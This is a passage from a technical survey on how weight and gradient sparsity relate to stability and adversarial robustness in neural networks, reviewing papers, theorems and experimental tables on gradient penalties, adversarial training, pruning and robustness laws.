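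W₂W₁ = [[1, 1, 1, 1], [1, −1, 1, −1], [1, 1, −1, −1], [1, −1, −1, 1]].

This product is the 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix. The gradient of each output is one of its rows, so each output depends equally strongly on all four inputs. The Hoyer and Gini measures of each gradient are both 0, their lowest value.

The gap widens with size. *Flexible Multi-layer Sparse Approximations of Matrices and Applications* (2015) presents an algorithm that splits a Hadamard matrix with n = 2ᴺ rows into N factors with at most 2n non-zero entries each, and reports exact results up to n = 1,024. In a network built from the ten factors for n = 1,024, only about 0.2% of the weights in each layer would be non-zero. If biases kept all its units active, each output would still depend equally on all 1,024 inputs.

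A network with dense layers can also have a sparse gradient. Let W₂ be the 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix and W₁ the same matrix divided by 4. Neither matrix contains a zero, but their product is the identity matrix. At (4, 1, 1, 1) all the hidden units are active, so each output equals one input and its gradient has one non-zero entry.

Gradient sparsity is therefore a property of the explanation of a single prediction, unlike weight sparsity, which is a property of the mechanism. The main exception is a column of zeros in W₁, which removes a feature from the computation and makes its entry zero in every input gradient.

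### An ℓ1 penalty on the input gradient

The direct way to get sparse gradients is to penalise their ℓ1 norm during training. Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *The Neural LASSO*, minimise

prediction loss + λ‖∇ₓ (1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x)‖₁,

where p_k(x) is the predicted probability of class k and K is the number of classes. They chose the gradient of the log probabilities because penalising it worked better in their tests than penalising the gradients of the probabilities or log-odds. Unlike the ℓ1 norm of a layer, this penalty does not change when someone rescales a hidden unit, because it depends only on the function that the network computes.

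The experiments compared the method with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, using fully connected networks with hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLU units. The "effective number of features" is the average, over inputs, of the number of features whose gradient entry is at least a tenth of the largest for that input. AUC is the probability that the network scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

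| Dataset and number of features | Effective features: no penalty | Weight penalty | Gradient penalty | AUC: no penalty | Weight penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 49 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0.943 | 0.961 | 0.994 |
| Income, 89 | 35 | 15 | 9 | 0.905 | 0.910 | 0.910 |
| Sepsis deaths, 47 | 35 | 27 | 20 | 0.708 | 0.816 | 0.827 |
| Newsgroups, 5,000 | 4,167 | 269 | 35 | 0.900 | 0.862 | 0.820 |

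The gradient penalty always gave the fewest effective features, although the weight penalty always gave the smallest weights. On the income data, for example, the weight penalty reduced the sum of absolute weights from 792 to 55, while the gradient penalty reduced it only to 406.

Sparse gradients can be useful even without a sparse network, as the synthetic data illustrate. The inputs fall into six regions, and in each region the label is the sign of the product of two features that depend on the region. The correct explanation of any one prediction is therefore short, although the network needs many features overall. With the gradient penalty, the network used an average of two features per prediction, the correct number.

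In the sepsis networks, the weight penalty tended to remove hidden units from the first layer, while the gradient penalty tended to remove features. The weight-penalised network's gradients also stayed almost constant across patients, much like the coefficients of a logistic regression. They usually kept the same sign whatever the value of a laboratory test, even where this made no clinical sense. The gradient-penalised network often learned associations that changed smoothly outside the normal range.

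The method lowered the AUC considerably on the newsgroup articles, probably because many words each carry a little information about the topic. In Ross and colleagues' convolutional networks for images, the penalty reduced the effective number of pixels from 408 to 166 for handwritten digits, but only from 1,472 to 1,432 for CIFAR-10, where accuracy also fell from 80.9% to 79.3%. Early tests suggested that the penalty also makes predictions less certain, which is plausible because the gradient of a log probability becomes large when the probability is close to zero.

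### Attacks on a linear model

Ross and Doshi-Velez's follow-up paper, *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), found that penalising input gradients also protects networks against adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to cause errors. Conversely, adversarial training, which trains a network on such inputs, tends to make its gradients sparser, although it was not designed for that purpose.

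A linear model shows where the effect comes from. Let the score be wᵀx + b and the label y be 1 or −1, so that the prediction is correct when y(wᵀx + b) is positive. An attacker may change each feature by at most ε, which is a limit on the ℓ∞ norm of the change δ. The attack changes y(wᵀx + b) by

y(w₁δ₁ + ⋯ + wₙδₙ).

Each term is at least −ε|w_i|, and the attacker reaches this minimum by choosing δ_i = −yε·sign(w_i). The worst attack therefore lowers the score of the correct answer by ε(|w₁| + ⋯ + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁. With w = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, the score falls by 0.7. The ℓ1 norm appears because it is the dual of the ℓ∞ norm.

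Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived this for logistic regression. Adversarial training then minimises the average of

ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(wᵀx + b))).

Goodfellow and colleagues' printed formula also multiplies the ε‖w‖₁ term by y, which would reward large weights for one of the classes. The term resembles an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, but it is inside the loss. Once the model classifies an example correctly by a wide margin, the loss is nearly flat and the penalty almost disappears. An ordinary ℓ1 penalty never disappears, and in a deep network it overestimates the harm an attacker can do. Goodfellow and colleagues successfully trained networks on handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, whereas an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with coefficient 0.0025 left the training error above 5%.

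For linear regression, the link to sparsity is exact enough to say when it holds. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, write the worst squared error on one example as

(|y − βᵀx| + ε‖β‖₁)².

If there are more features than examples and the examples are linearly independent, every ε up to some threshold gives the coefficients with the smallest ℓ1 norm among those that fit the data perfectly. If ε is large enough, all the coefficients are zero. Suppose the only training example is x = (3, 4) with y = 12. Any ε below 4 gives β = (0, 3), the corner of the diamond in the earlier example of an ℓ1 penalty, and any ε above 4 gives (0, 0).

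Between these extremes, the solution can be close to the Lasso solution, which comes from linear regression with an ℓ1 penalty. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables, as the penalty grew, the two methods set coefficients to zero in almost the same way. When Ribeiro and colleagues limited the attack's Euclidean length instead, the results resembled those of ridge regression, which uses a squared penalty.

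### Theorems and experiments on concise explanations

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, extend the argument to explanations. Their theorems cover one-layer networks, F(x) = A(wᵀx) with a differentiable A, which include logistic regression. They explain predictions with Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input u to x and multiplies each entry by x_i − u_i. For a one-layer network, the score of feature i is

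(F(x) − F(u)) · w_i(x_i − u_i) / wᵀ(x − u).

A feature with zero weight gets a score of zero, so sparse weights give sparse explanations.

The theorem on sparseness describes one step of adversarial training. Define the strength of a feature as half the difference between its averages in the two classes, and suppose that, given the label, the feature is independent of all the others. If the weight has the right sign, one step moves it away from zero by an expected amount of at most

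g(strength − ε),

where g is the average slope of the loss, which is never negative, and the learning rate is 1. With ε = 0.1, the weight of a feature with strength 0.05 shrinks on average by at least 0.05g. The weight of a feature with strength 0.5 grows as long as it is small. In ordinary training ε is 0, so the bound is positive for both features and guarantees no shrinkage.

This explains why adversarial training removes weak features, but not where training ends up, because the theorem covers only the average effect of a single step. It also assumes that features are independent given the label, which real features, especially neighbouring pixels, seldom are. The theorem still applies to a group of dependent features if the group as a whole is independent of the rest, but then it bounds only the group's average shrinkage.

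The theorem on stability states that two training objectives are identical for one-layer networks with a convex, non-decreasing loss. One is the adversarial loss. The other is the ordinary loss plus

max over x′ of ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁,

where each feature of x′ is within ε of x, and IG(x, x′) is the Integrated Gradients explanation of how the loss changes between the two inputs. The proof uses the fact that the worst x′ is the attack derived above.

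Chalasani and colleagues interpret the added term as a penalty on unstable explanations, but this reading is loose. They start with the change in the explanation of the network's output. They then replace the output with the loss, and the difference between two explanations with a single explanation of the change in loss, justifying both steps only informally. The resulting term limits how much the loss can rise at nearby inputs, which is closer to output stability than to explanation stability.

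In the experiments, they compared adversarial training with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights. The table gives the increase in the Gini index of the Integrated Gradients scores over ordinary training, and the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

| Dataset | Gini increase: adversarial | Gini increase: ℓ1 penalty | Accuracy lost: adversarial | Accuracy lost: ℓ1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
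| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 0.008 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.57 | 1.51 |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The weight penalty worked about as well as adversarial training for the mushroom and spam classifiers, which are logistic regressions, but it barely helped for the image classifiers, which are deep convolutional networks. This fits the Hadamard example, because sparse weights lead directly to sparse explanations only when the model has one layer.

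The increases for images look small partly because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the pixel value. Most MNIST pixels are black, so they score zero under any training method, which leaves less room for improvement.

### A theorem for two-layer ReLU networks

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, go one layer further. They study classifiers for two classes, labelled 0 and 1, with m hidden units:

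f(x) = b₀ + Σ_j a_j ReLU(w_jᵀx + b_j).

Training minimises

average loss + ε·V(f) + λ·½Σ_j(a_j² + ‖w_j‖₂²).

The last term is weight decay. V(f) measures vulnerability to attack. It is the furthest an attacker could move the output in the wrong direction by changing each feature by up to ε, divided by ε and averaged over the training examples.

For small ε, V(f) is close to the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Suppose that (2, 1) has label 0 in the example network, so the attacker tries to raise the output. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can raise it from 10 to 10.7, which contributes 0.7/0.1 = 7, the same as the gradient's ℓ1 norm. The two differ near a boundary between linear regions. At (−0.05, 1) the gradient is (0, 4), but the attacker can also activate the unit for x₁, so the contribution is 5.5 instead of 4.

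The theorem describes what happens as the number of training examples n and the number of hidden units grow to infinity while ε and λ shrink to zero. Some subsequence of the best networks then converges to a function that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all such functions, minimises

average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ over the data + α[f].

Here α is the limit of λ/ε. The complexity norm [f], or Barron semi-norm, is the smallest weight-decay penalty of any two-layer network, possibly infinitely wide, that represents f. Adding a constant to f does not change [f]. If f is linear with weights w, the expression becomes ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂. If the example network's inputs are uniformly distributed over the square [−1, 1]², the average gradient norm is (7 + 3 + 4 + 0)/4 = 3.5 and [f] is at most 7.

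The ℓ1 norm favours sparse gradients for the same reason it favours sparse coefficients in a linear model. Among classifiers that predict equally well, the limit problem favours those that are flat at most inputs and, where they must change, change along few features. Lunk and colleagues illustrate this with two-dimensional data that include a square where both labels are equally likely, so any boundary through it is equally accurate. Ordinary training drew a jagged boundary there, while their objective and adversarial training both gave mostly horizontal and vertical lines. Limiting the attack's Euclidean length instead gave roughly diagonal lines.

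#### Assumptions

The loss must be Lipschitz continuous in the output, and constant classifiers must do strictly worse than the best classifier. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, meets both conditions if each class has positive probability. The two classes must have continuous densities, with some data everywhere in the input region. Some function with finite [f] must also reach the lowest expected loss.

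These last conditions are unlikely to hold for photographs, which fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. If the classes never overlap, cross-entropy has no minimum, because scaling up a perfect classifier's output always lowers the loss.

The quantities must also grow and shrink at compatible rates:

(ln n)^(3/2)/(ε√n) + 1/(ε√m) → 0, with λ/ε → α strictly between zero and infinity.

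Lunk and colleagues suggest m = n and ε = λ = n^(−1/3). With this choice, the first expression is still about 5 for a million examples and falls below 1 only beyond ten trillion. The proof requires these rates. Real networks may behave like the limit much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

#### Measurements on CIFAR-10

The closest match to the theorem is a two-layer network with 4,096 hidden units that distinguishes frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. The Hoyer measure of its gradients was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay. It rose to 0.22 with the new objective and 0.20 with standard adversarial training.

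Lunk and colleagues also trained ResNet18 on all ten classes with a range of attack budgets. As the budget grew, the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient fell, more entries lay below each threshold, and the Hoyer measure rose. Even small budgets made the gradients sparser and reduced accuracy only slightly. ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet showed the same trend.

Training against Euclidean attacks also changed the gradient's ℓ1 norm, but the Hoyer measure stayed about the same or fell. The ℓ1 norm alone is therefore poor evidence of sparsity. The Hoyer results support the claim that the ℓ∞ limit is what makes the gradients sparse. However, most entries in these sparse gradients are extremely small and very few are exactly zero, so the networks would fail the strict ℓ0 definition.

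#### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem does not apply to ResNet18 or to any other network with more than one hidden layer. Lunk and colleagues expect it to extend to deep residual networks, for which a suitable complexity norm exists, but not readily to other deep networks. The theorem also concerns their own training objective, which is identical to standard adversarial training only for special losses. It assumes that training comes very close to the best possible network, which no one can guarantee in practice.

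The biggest gap between the theorem and practice is probably the attack budget ε. In the theorem, ε goes to zero as the dataset grows, whereas in practice people use a fixed budget. All the measurements also use fixed budgets, and in them sparsity increases with ε. On a fixed dataset, letting ε go to zero leads back to ordinary training. The theorem therefore identifies a plausible cause of the sparsity but does not predict how sparse the gradients will be for a given budget.

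### Choosing the attack to shape the map

If an ℓ∞ limit on the attack produces an ℓ1 penalty on the gradient, other limits should produce other penalties. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, turn this into a method. They let the attacker choose any change δ but charge a cost h(δ). If g is the gradient of the loss, the attacker gains approximately

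max over δ of gᵀδ − h(δ).

This maximum is a function of g called the Fenchel conjugate of h, and adversarial training penalises it. To get a particular penalty, one works backwards to the cost:

| Attacker's limit or cost | Penalty on the gradient g | Intended map |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel changes by at most ε | ε‖g‖₁ | Few pixels |
| Each patch of pixels changes by a Euclidean length of at most ε | ε times the sum of the patches' Euclidean lengths in g | Few patches |
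| Changes up to ε₁ are free, larger ones cost (excess)²/(4ε₂) | ε₁‖g‖₁ + ε₂‖g‖₂² | Few pixels, chosen more stably |
| Changes to unimportant pixels are cheap | Weighted sum of squares of g | Agreement with a human's attention |

The approximation's error is at most Kr²/2 for attacks of Euclidean length up to r if the loss is gradient-stable with constant K. ReLU networks generally have no such constant, so for them the table is only a guide. When Gong and colleagues pass from the loss to the saliency map of the predicted probability p, they multiply the map by p, but for cross-entropy they should divide by it. The difference is small when the network is confident, but their version makes the penalty smaller for less confident predictions, when it should be larger.

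They tested the method on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. DiffROAR removes either the pixels that the map ranks lowest or those it ranks highest, and compares how much predictive information remains in the images in each case. A higher score suggests that the map ranks the relevant pixels highly.

| Penalty on the gradient | Gini index | DiffROAR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
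| None | 46.5% | 1.81% | 89.0% |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.01 | 56.7% | 2.95% | 90.5% |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.10 | 65.5% | 1.97% | 78.9% |
| Patches, ε = 0.10 | 50.1% | 2.57% | 86.8% |
| ℓ1 and squares, ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.05 | 57.4% | 3.24% | 87.7% |

Slightly sparse maps were better than those from ordinary training, and the network lost no accuracy. The sparsest maps were hardly better than the ordinary ones, and the network that produced them lost ten points of accuracy. Maximising sparsity is therefore a bad goal, at least on these images.

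Penalising the gradient directly, as Ross and colleagues did, failed to produce structured maps in the same tests. Gong and colleagues attribute this to how hard the penalty is to optimise, which would also explain the weak CIFAR-10 result in *The Neural LASSO*. One can also train normally and delete the small entries of the map afterwards. In one example this raised the Gini index from 42% to 72%, but a measure of fidelity to the original gradient fell by more than 82%. Adversarial training reached a Gini index of 70% without this loss, because the map is still the network's actual gradient.

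The last penalty in the table of attacks used records of where experts looked when identifying birds. The overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the saliency map and in the gaze map rose from 33% to 51%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%.

### How people rate sparser maps

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps from three kinds of network. One was trained normally, one adversarially, and one adversarially with a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps. The Gini values and accuracies below are for CIFAR-10, while the ratings, from 1 to 5, cover both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST.

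| Training | Gini index | Accuracy | "Sufficient information" | "I trust the classification" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.49 | 90.9% | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 80.5% | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Adversarial with blurring | 0.67 | 80.8% | 3.33 | 3.14 |

The students clearly preferred the sparser maps. But blurring raised the rating for sufficient information without making the maps sparser, so something besides sparsity also mattered. Some students described the maps from plain adversarial training as sharp but incomplete.

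The ratings also measure satisfaction, not understanding. Trust rose by about a point even though adversarial training had made the CIFAR-10 network wrong about twice as often. In a test that removes the highest-ranked pixels, the sparser maps were only slightly more faithful on CIFAR-10 (a score of 0.23 compared with 0.20) and no more faithful on Fashion-MNIST.

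## How sparsity and stability constrain each other

A limit on the number of non-zero weights does not limit how steep a network can be. Multiplying W₂ = [1, 1] by 100 in the example network leaves each layer with 2 non-zero weights but raises the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of the output from 5 to 500. The Hoyer and Gini measures don't change either, because they ignore scale.

Norm limits do bound the constant if they cover every layer. The spectral norm of a matrix never exceeds its Frobenius norm, which never exceeds its ℓ1 norm. If ‖W_l‖₁ ≤ t_l for every layer, the product bound gives

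Lip(f) ≤ t_L ⋯ t₂ t₁.

For the example network this is 2 × 7 = 14, well above the true value of 5. Row and column group norms also work, since they are at least as large as the Frobenius norm.

Gradient stability depends more on the nonlinearity than on sparsity. A ReLU network has no finite gradient constant unless it is affine, however few weights it has. With softplus, the layer recursion bounds the gradient constant in terms of spectral norms, so limits on the ℓ1 norms bound it too. In the example network, using ℓ1 norms in the recursion gives a bound of (β/4) × 7² × 2 = 24.5β, while the true constant is 4β.

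### A bound from counts and entry sizes

A count does give a bound if the size of the entries is also limited. Suppose a matrix W has at most r non-zero entries in each row and c in each column, and no entry is larger than M in absolute value. Then

‖W‖₂ ≤ M√(rc).

To prove this, take any vector x and let S_i be the positions of the non-zero entries in row i. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the square of an inner product is at most the product of the two squared lengths, so

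(Σ_{j∈S_i} W[i, j] x_j)² ≤ (Σ_{j∈S_i} W[i, j]²)(Σ_{j∈S_i} x_j²) ≤ rM² Σ_{j∈S_i} x_j².

The left side is the square of the i-th entry of Wx. When we sum over all rows, each x_j² appears once for every non-zero entry in column j, which is at most c times. So ‖Wx‖₂² ≤ rcM²‖x‖₂², which proves the bound.

For the example network, the bound gives 4 for W₁ and √2 for W₂, and both are exact. No smaller bound can hold for all r, c and M, because a block of c rows and r columns filled with M has a spectral norm equal to the bound. Sparsity can lower the bound a lot. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix whose entries are at most 0.1 in magnitude, the bound is 100 if the matrix is full and 1 if each row and column has ten non-zero weights.

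### The same count in different places

The remaining weights of a sparse network often grow to make up for the missing ones. Whether the layer then becomes more or less stable depends on where the weights are. The table compares three 100 × 100 matrices with the same Frobenius norm, 10, in which all non-zero weights are positive and equal:

| Non-zero weights | Size of each | Largest row sum | Spectral norm |
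|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 400, filling four rows | 0.5 | 50 | 10 |
| 400, four in each row and column | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The largest row sum is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector in the ℓ∞ norm. By this measure, concentrating the weights in four rows makes the layer five times more sensitive, while spreading them out makes it five times less sensitive, even though both sparse matrices have the same number of nonzero weights.

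*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) defines both properties for fully connected ReLU networks. It uses Lipschitz continuity as its stability property and compressibility as its version of sparsity. A list of numbers is compressible if setting all but its k largest entries to zero changes it by at most a fraction ε of its norm. The paper applies this definition to the ℓ1 norms of the rows of a layer's weight matrix, to describe layers in which a few units dominate, and to the matrix's singular values, to describe layers close to low rank.

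Compressibility ignores scale, so arbitrary scaling would make any direct relation between it and the Lipschitz constant meaningless. The paper therefore separates structure from scale and proves that each layer's norm is at most a compressibility term times the Frobenius norm. This bound grows as fewer rows or singular values dominate. The bound for rows also shrinks when each row has fewer large entries, which agrees with the last line of the table.

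A layer's spectral norm can increase without increasing the network's Lipschitz constant. Moving both nonzero weights of the example's W₁ into the first row gives [[3, 4], [0, 0]], which raises the layer's spectral norm from 4 to 5 and the product bound from 5.66 to 7.07. The network then computes ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), whose Lipschitz constant is still 5.

The experiments suggest that the effect reaches the output in trained networks. Barsbey and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 while holding the Frobenius norm of the weights fixed. The more compressible networks were less accurate under attack. On MNIST, the attacks also aligned more closely with the few directions that the first layer stretched most. The trend was the same for convolutional networks and transformers, and it persisted under adversarial training. An ordinary group-norm penalty shrinks the weights,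 which improves robustness, but also concentrates them, which reduces it. In their tests, the harm eventually outweighed the benefit.

### Pruning and robustness

Earlier work argued that sparse weights make a network more stable. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (2020) bases this claim on the product bound, which falls when the weight matrices have smaller norms. But a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller Lipschitz constant, and deleting weights lowers the bound only if the remaining ones don't grow.

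Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, offer a theorem. They delete each hidden-layer weight at random, with probability α_j in layer j, and prove that the expected local Lipschitz constant is at most

c(1 − η(α₁, α₂, …)),

where c depends on the weights before deletion and η increases with every α_j. This sounds like a direct link from sparsity to stability, but the proof obtains η from the chance that every unit in the last hidden layer is inactive. The network's output is then constant. For one hidden layer of 100 units with 100 non-zero inputs, deleting 90% of the weights gives η = 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 10⁻⁴⁵⁷. The theorem therefore guarantees almost no improvement for any network that still works. It also covers only random deletion from fixed weights, not pruning by size followed by retraining.

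In one study, moderate sparsity made deep networks more robust and extreme sparsity made them less so. For linear classifiers, the study's analysis linked sparse weights to robustness against ℓ∞ attacks but not Euclidean attacks. This fits the duality of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms.

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, try to explain why extreme sparsity hurts. The condition number κ of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. Heavy pruning tends to raise κ, and makes it infinite if a square matrix loses a whole row. They prove that the local Lipschitz constant L of the difference between two class scores satisfies

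L ≤ 2κ‖W‖.

However, κ is never below 1, so this bound is weaker than L ≤ 2‖W‖, which follows from the definition of the spectral norm. It gives no reason to expect L to rise with κ. In the example network, deleting the 3 from W₁ makes the condition number infinite but lowers the output's constant from 5 to 4. When the condition number is large, the output can change by a large fraction of its own size, because some inputs produce very small outputs. The theorem does not explain the drop in robustness that Feng and colleagues observe at high pruning rates, though the drop may well be real.

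### Rotating the inputs

A stable network need not be sparse. Suppose the example network receives new inputs z₁ and z₂, which are the old ones rotated by 45 degrees, so that x₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and x₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2. To compute the same outputs, its first layer becomes

W₁ = [[2.12, −2.12], [2.83, 2.83]].

A rotation preserves the distance between any two inputs and the length of every gradient, so neither Euclidean constant changes. The sparsity of W₁ does:

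| Measure | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero weights in W₁ | 2 | 4 |
| ℓ1 norm of W₁ | 7 | 9.90 |
| Row group norm of W₁ | 7 | 7 |
| Output constant, Euclidean | 5 | 5 |
| Output constant, ℓ∞ | 7 | 5.66 |
| Gradient constant with softplus, Euclidean | 4β | 4β |

Sparsity of individual connections therefore depends on the choice of input coordinates, while Euclidean stability does not. The row group norm stays the same because it depends only on the Euclidean length of each row. The ℓ∞ constant changes because the ℓ∞ norm, like the ℓ1 norm, depends on the coordinate axes.

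The gap can be much larger. The 100 × 100 identity matrix has 100 non-zero entries and an ℓ1 norm of 100. A 100 × 100 Hadamard matrix divided by 10 has 10,000 non-zero entries and an ℓ1 norm of 1,000. Both preserve the length of every vector, so either could be a layer of a 1-Lipschitz network.

Dependence on the coordinates is arguably an advantage for interpretability. If x₁ is a person's income and x₂ is their age, each hidden unit of the original network uses one familiar quantity, while each unit of the rotated network uses a mixture of the two, which is harder to describe. The two networks are equally stable. Similarly, *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that without a sparsity requirement in sparse autoencoders, many rotated sets of features describe a network's activations equally well, and that sparsity rules out most of them.

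### Fitting noisy data with few weights

So far, nothing prevents a network from being both very sparse and very stable, and a network with no non-zero weights is perfectly both. A conflict can arise when the network must also fit data. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that if a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples with d input features, its Euclidean Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

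√(nd/p).

The theorem has these conditions:

- The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise, so that even the best possible prediction has an expected squared error of σ² > 0.
- The model fits the training labels better than this, with an average squared error of at most σ² − ε.
- The parameters are bounded, and a small change to them changes the output by a limited amount.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry. This means that a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its average by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c.
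- The dimension d is large compared with cL²σ²/ε².

A uniform distribution on a sphere and a high-dimensional Gaussian scaled so that a typical input has length about 1 both satisfy isoperimetry. The theorem also applies to mixtures of such distributions if they do not have too many components.

The proof starts with a single function chosen before seeing the data. Isoperimetry makes a function with a small Lipschitz constant L nearly constant on most inputs, so it is unlikely to fit random labels. The probability that it fits all n of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the data, p must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p).

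Bubeck and Sellke prove a version of the bound for models in which at most s of the p parameters are non-zero. The main change is that s·log p replaces p. The bound holds even if training chooses which weights to keep after seeing the data, because the choice of positions adds only about s·log p to the logarithm of the number of functions. Training a large network and then pruning it therefore does not avoid the bound. They make the same point about distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. For deep networks the bound is weaker by a factor of the square root of the depth, though most of this loss disappears if the product of the layers' spectral norms stays moderate.

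Suppose there are 10,000 examples with 100 features each, and ignore constant factors and logarithms. A network with a million non-zero weights can fit the noise with a Lipschitz constant of order 1. With 10,000 non-zero weights, the minimum Lipschitz constant is of order 10. Pruning 99% of the weights therefore raises the minimum about tenfold, provided that the network still fits the noise.

That proviso matters for interpretability because people who want an interpretable model seldom want it to memorise noise. If the data come from the example network, scaled to suit the labels, with noise added, then that same network predicts new data as well as any model can. It has four non-zero weights, and its Lipschitz constant does not grow with the number of examples. The theorem does not apply to it because it doesn't fit the noise. The conflict between sparsity and stability is therefore probably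 less severe in practice than the formula implies.

The bound also concerns only the steepest part of the function. Bubeck and Sellke note that a model can fit the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small, so the gradient at a typical input need not be large. The bound does not cover gradient stability. Not every notion of smoothness conflicts with small network size, either. Bubeck and Sellke cite earlier work in which a two-layer network of the best possible size also achieves the best possible Barron norm, which is the complexity norm in the theorem of Lunk and colleagues.

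"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" compares its law with experiments on MNIST, which has n = 60,000 training images, and calls the comparison highly speculative. Digit images vary in far fewer ways than their 784 pixels allow. If their effective dimension d is between 15 and 150, the law's estimate of nd parameters comes to between about one and ten million. Other researchers had earlier found that accuracy under attack jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. The agreement is loose, but a rule that required only as many parameters as examples would have predicted far too few.

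### A law for classifiers

A classifier's Lipschitz constant depends on the scale of its output, so *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses class stability S, the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different decision. For the example network with a decision threshold of 5, this distance is 1 for the input (2, 1). Dividing both the output and the threshold by 100 does not change S.

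Their theorem covers a finite set F of classifiers for two classes, with log|F| at least as large as the number of examples n. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, and the theorem also assumes mild conditions on the shape of the input space and the decision regions. Let R* be the lowest true error rate of any classifier in the set, which must be above zero. With high probability, every classifier whose training error is below R* by at least ε satisfies

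S < max{ (3K/ε)√(c·log|F|/(nd)), √((8c/d)·log(6K/ε)) },

where K is a fixed number.

The quantity log|F| stands in for the number of parameters. If this number is about n, then S is at most of order 1/√d, so typical inputs lie close to the decision boundary when there are many features. Keeping S away from zero as d grows takes about nd parameters.

This law also has a sparse version, which follows from counting networks. If a network stores each weight in 8 bits and at most s of its P weights are non-zero, there are at most (256P)ˢ such networks, so log|F| is at most s·log(256P). The number of non-zero weights again determines the limit, up to a logarithmic factor. This version has the same exception as the law for regression: it restricts only classifiers that fit the training data better than any classifier in the set can predict new data.

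In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues found that wider networks had greater class stability. The experiments varied width, not weight sparsity, so they do not test the sparse version.

### Inactive units and local stability

Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, put sparsity and stability into a single definition, but their sparsity is activation sparsity. A network's hidden representation Φ is sparse local Lipschitz at x if there are a set of s inactive units, a radius r and a constant l such that, for every x′ within r of x,

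‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖₂ ≤ l‖x′ − x‖₂,

and all the units in the set remain inactive at x′. The full definition can also require some of the inputs to stay at zero.

For one ReLU layer, the radius r and the constant l are easy to calculate. Unit i receives w_iᵀx + b_i, where w_i is its row of weights and b_i is its bias. An inactive unit stays inactive if x moves by less than |w_iᵀx + b_i|/‖w_i‖₂. The method selects the s inactive units with the largest such distances, and r is the smallest of those s distances. These units output zero within the radius, so l is the spectral norm of the weight matrix without their rows.

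At (2, −1) in the example network, selecting the inactive second unit gives r = 4/4 = 1 and l = 3, and this l matches the network's local constant there. If the decision threshold is 5, the output of 6 has a margin of 1, so the decision cannot change within a distance of 1/3. The global constant of 5 guarantees this only within a distance of 1/5.

Selecting more units lowers l but usually shrinks r, so Muthukumar and Sulam search for the best compromise at each input. For typical trained networks, they report a constant two to three times smaller than the global one. Although they study robustness and not explanations, their definition may also help a person trying to understand a network, who can ignore the selected units within the radius and still get exactly the same output. A circuit found by freezing units at their averages has no such guarantee.

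### The sparsest stable curve

For functions of one variable, a model can be both sparse and stable. Aziznejad, Debarre and Unser (2021), in *Sparsest Univariate Learning Models Under Lipschitz Constraint*, describe "stability and interpretability" as two of the most desirable properties of a regression method. They measure stability by the Lipschitz constant and treat a curve with fewer straight pieces as simpler and therefore more interpretable.

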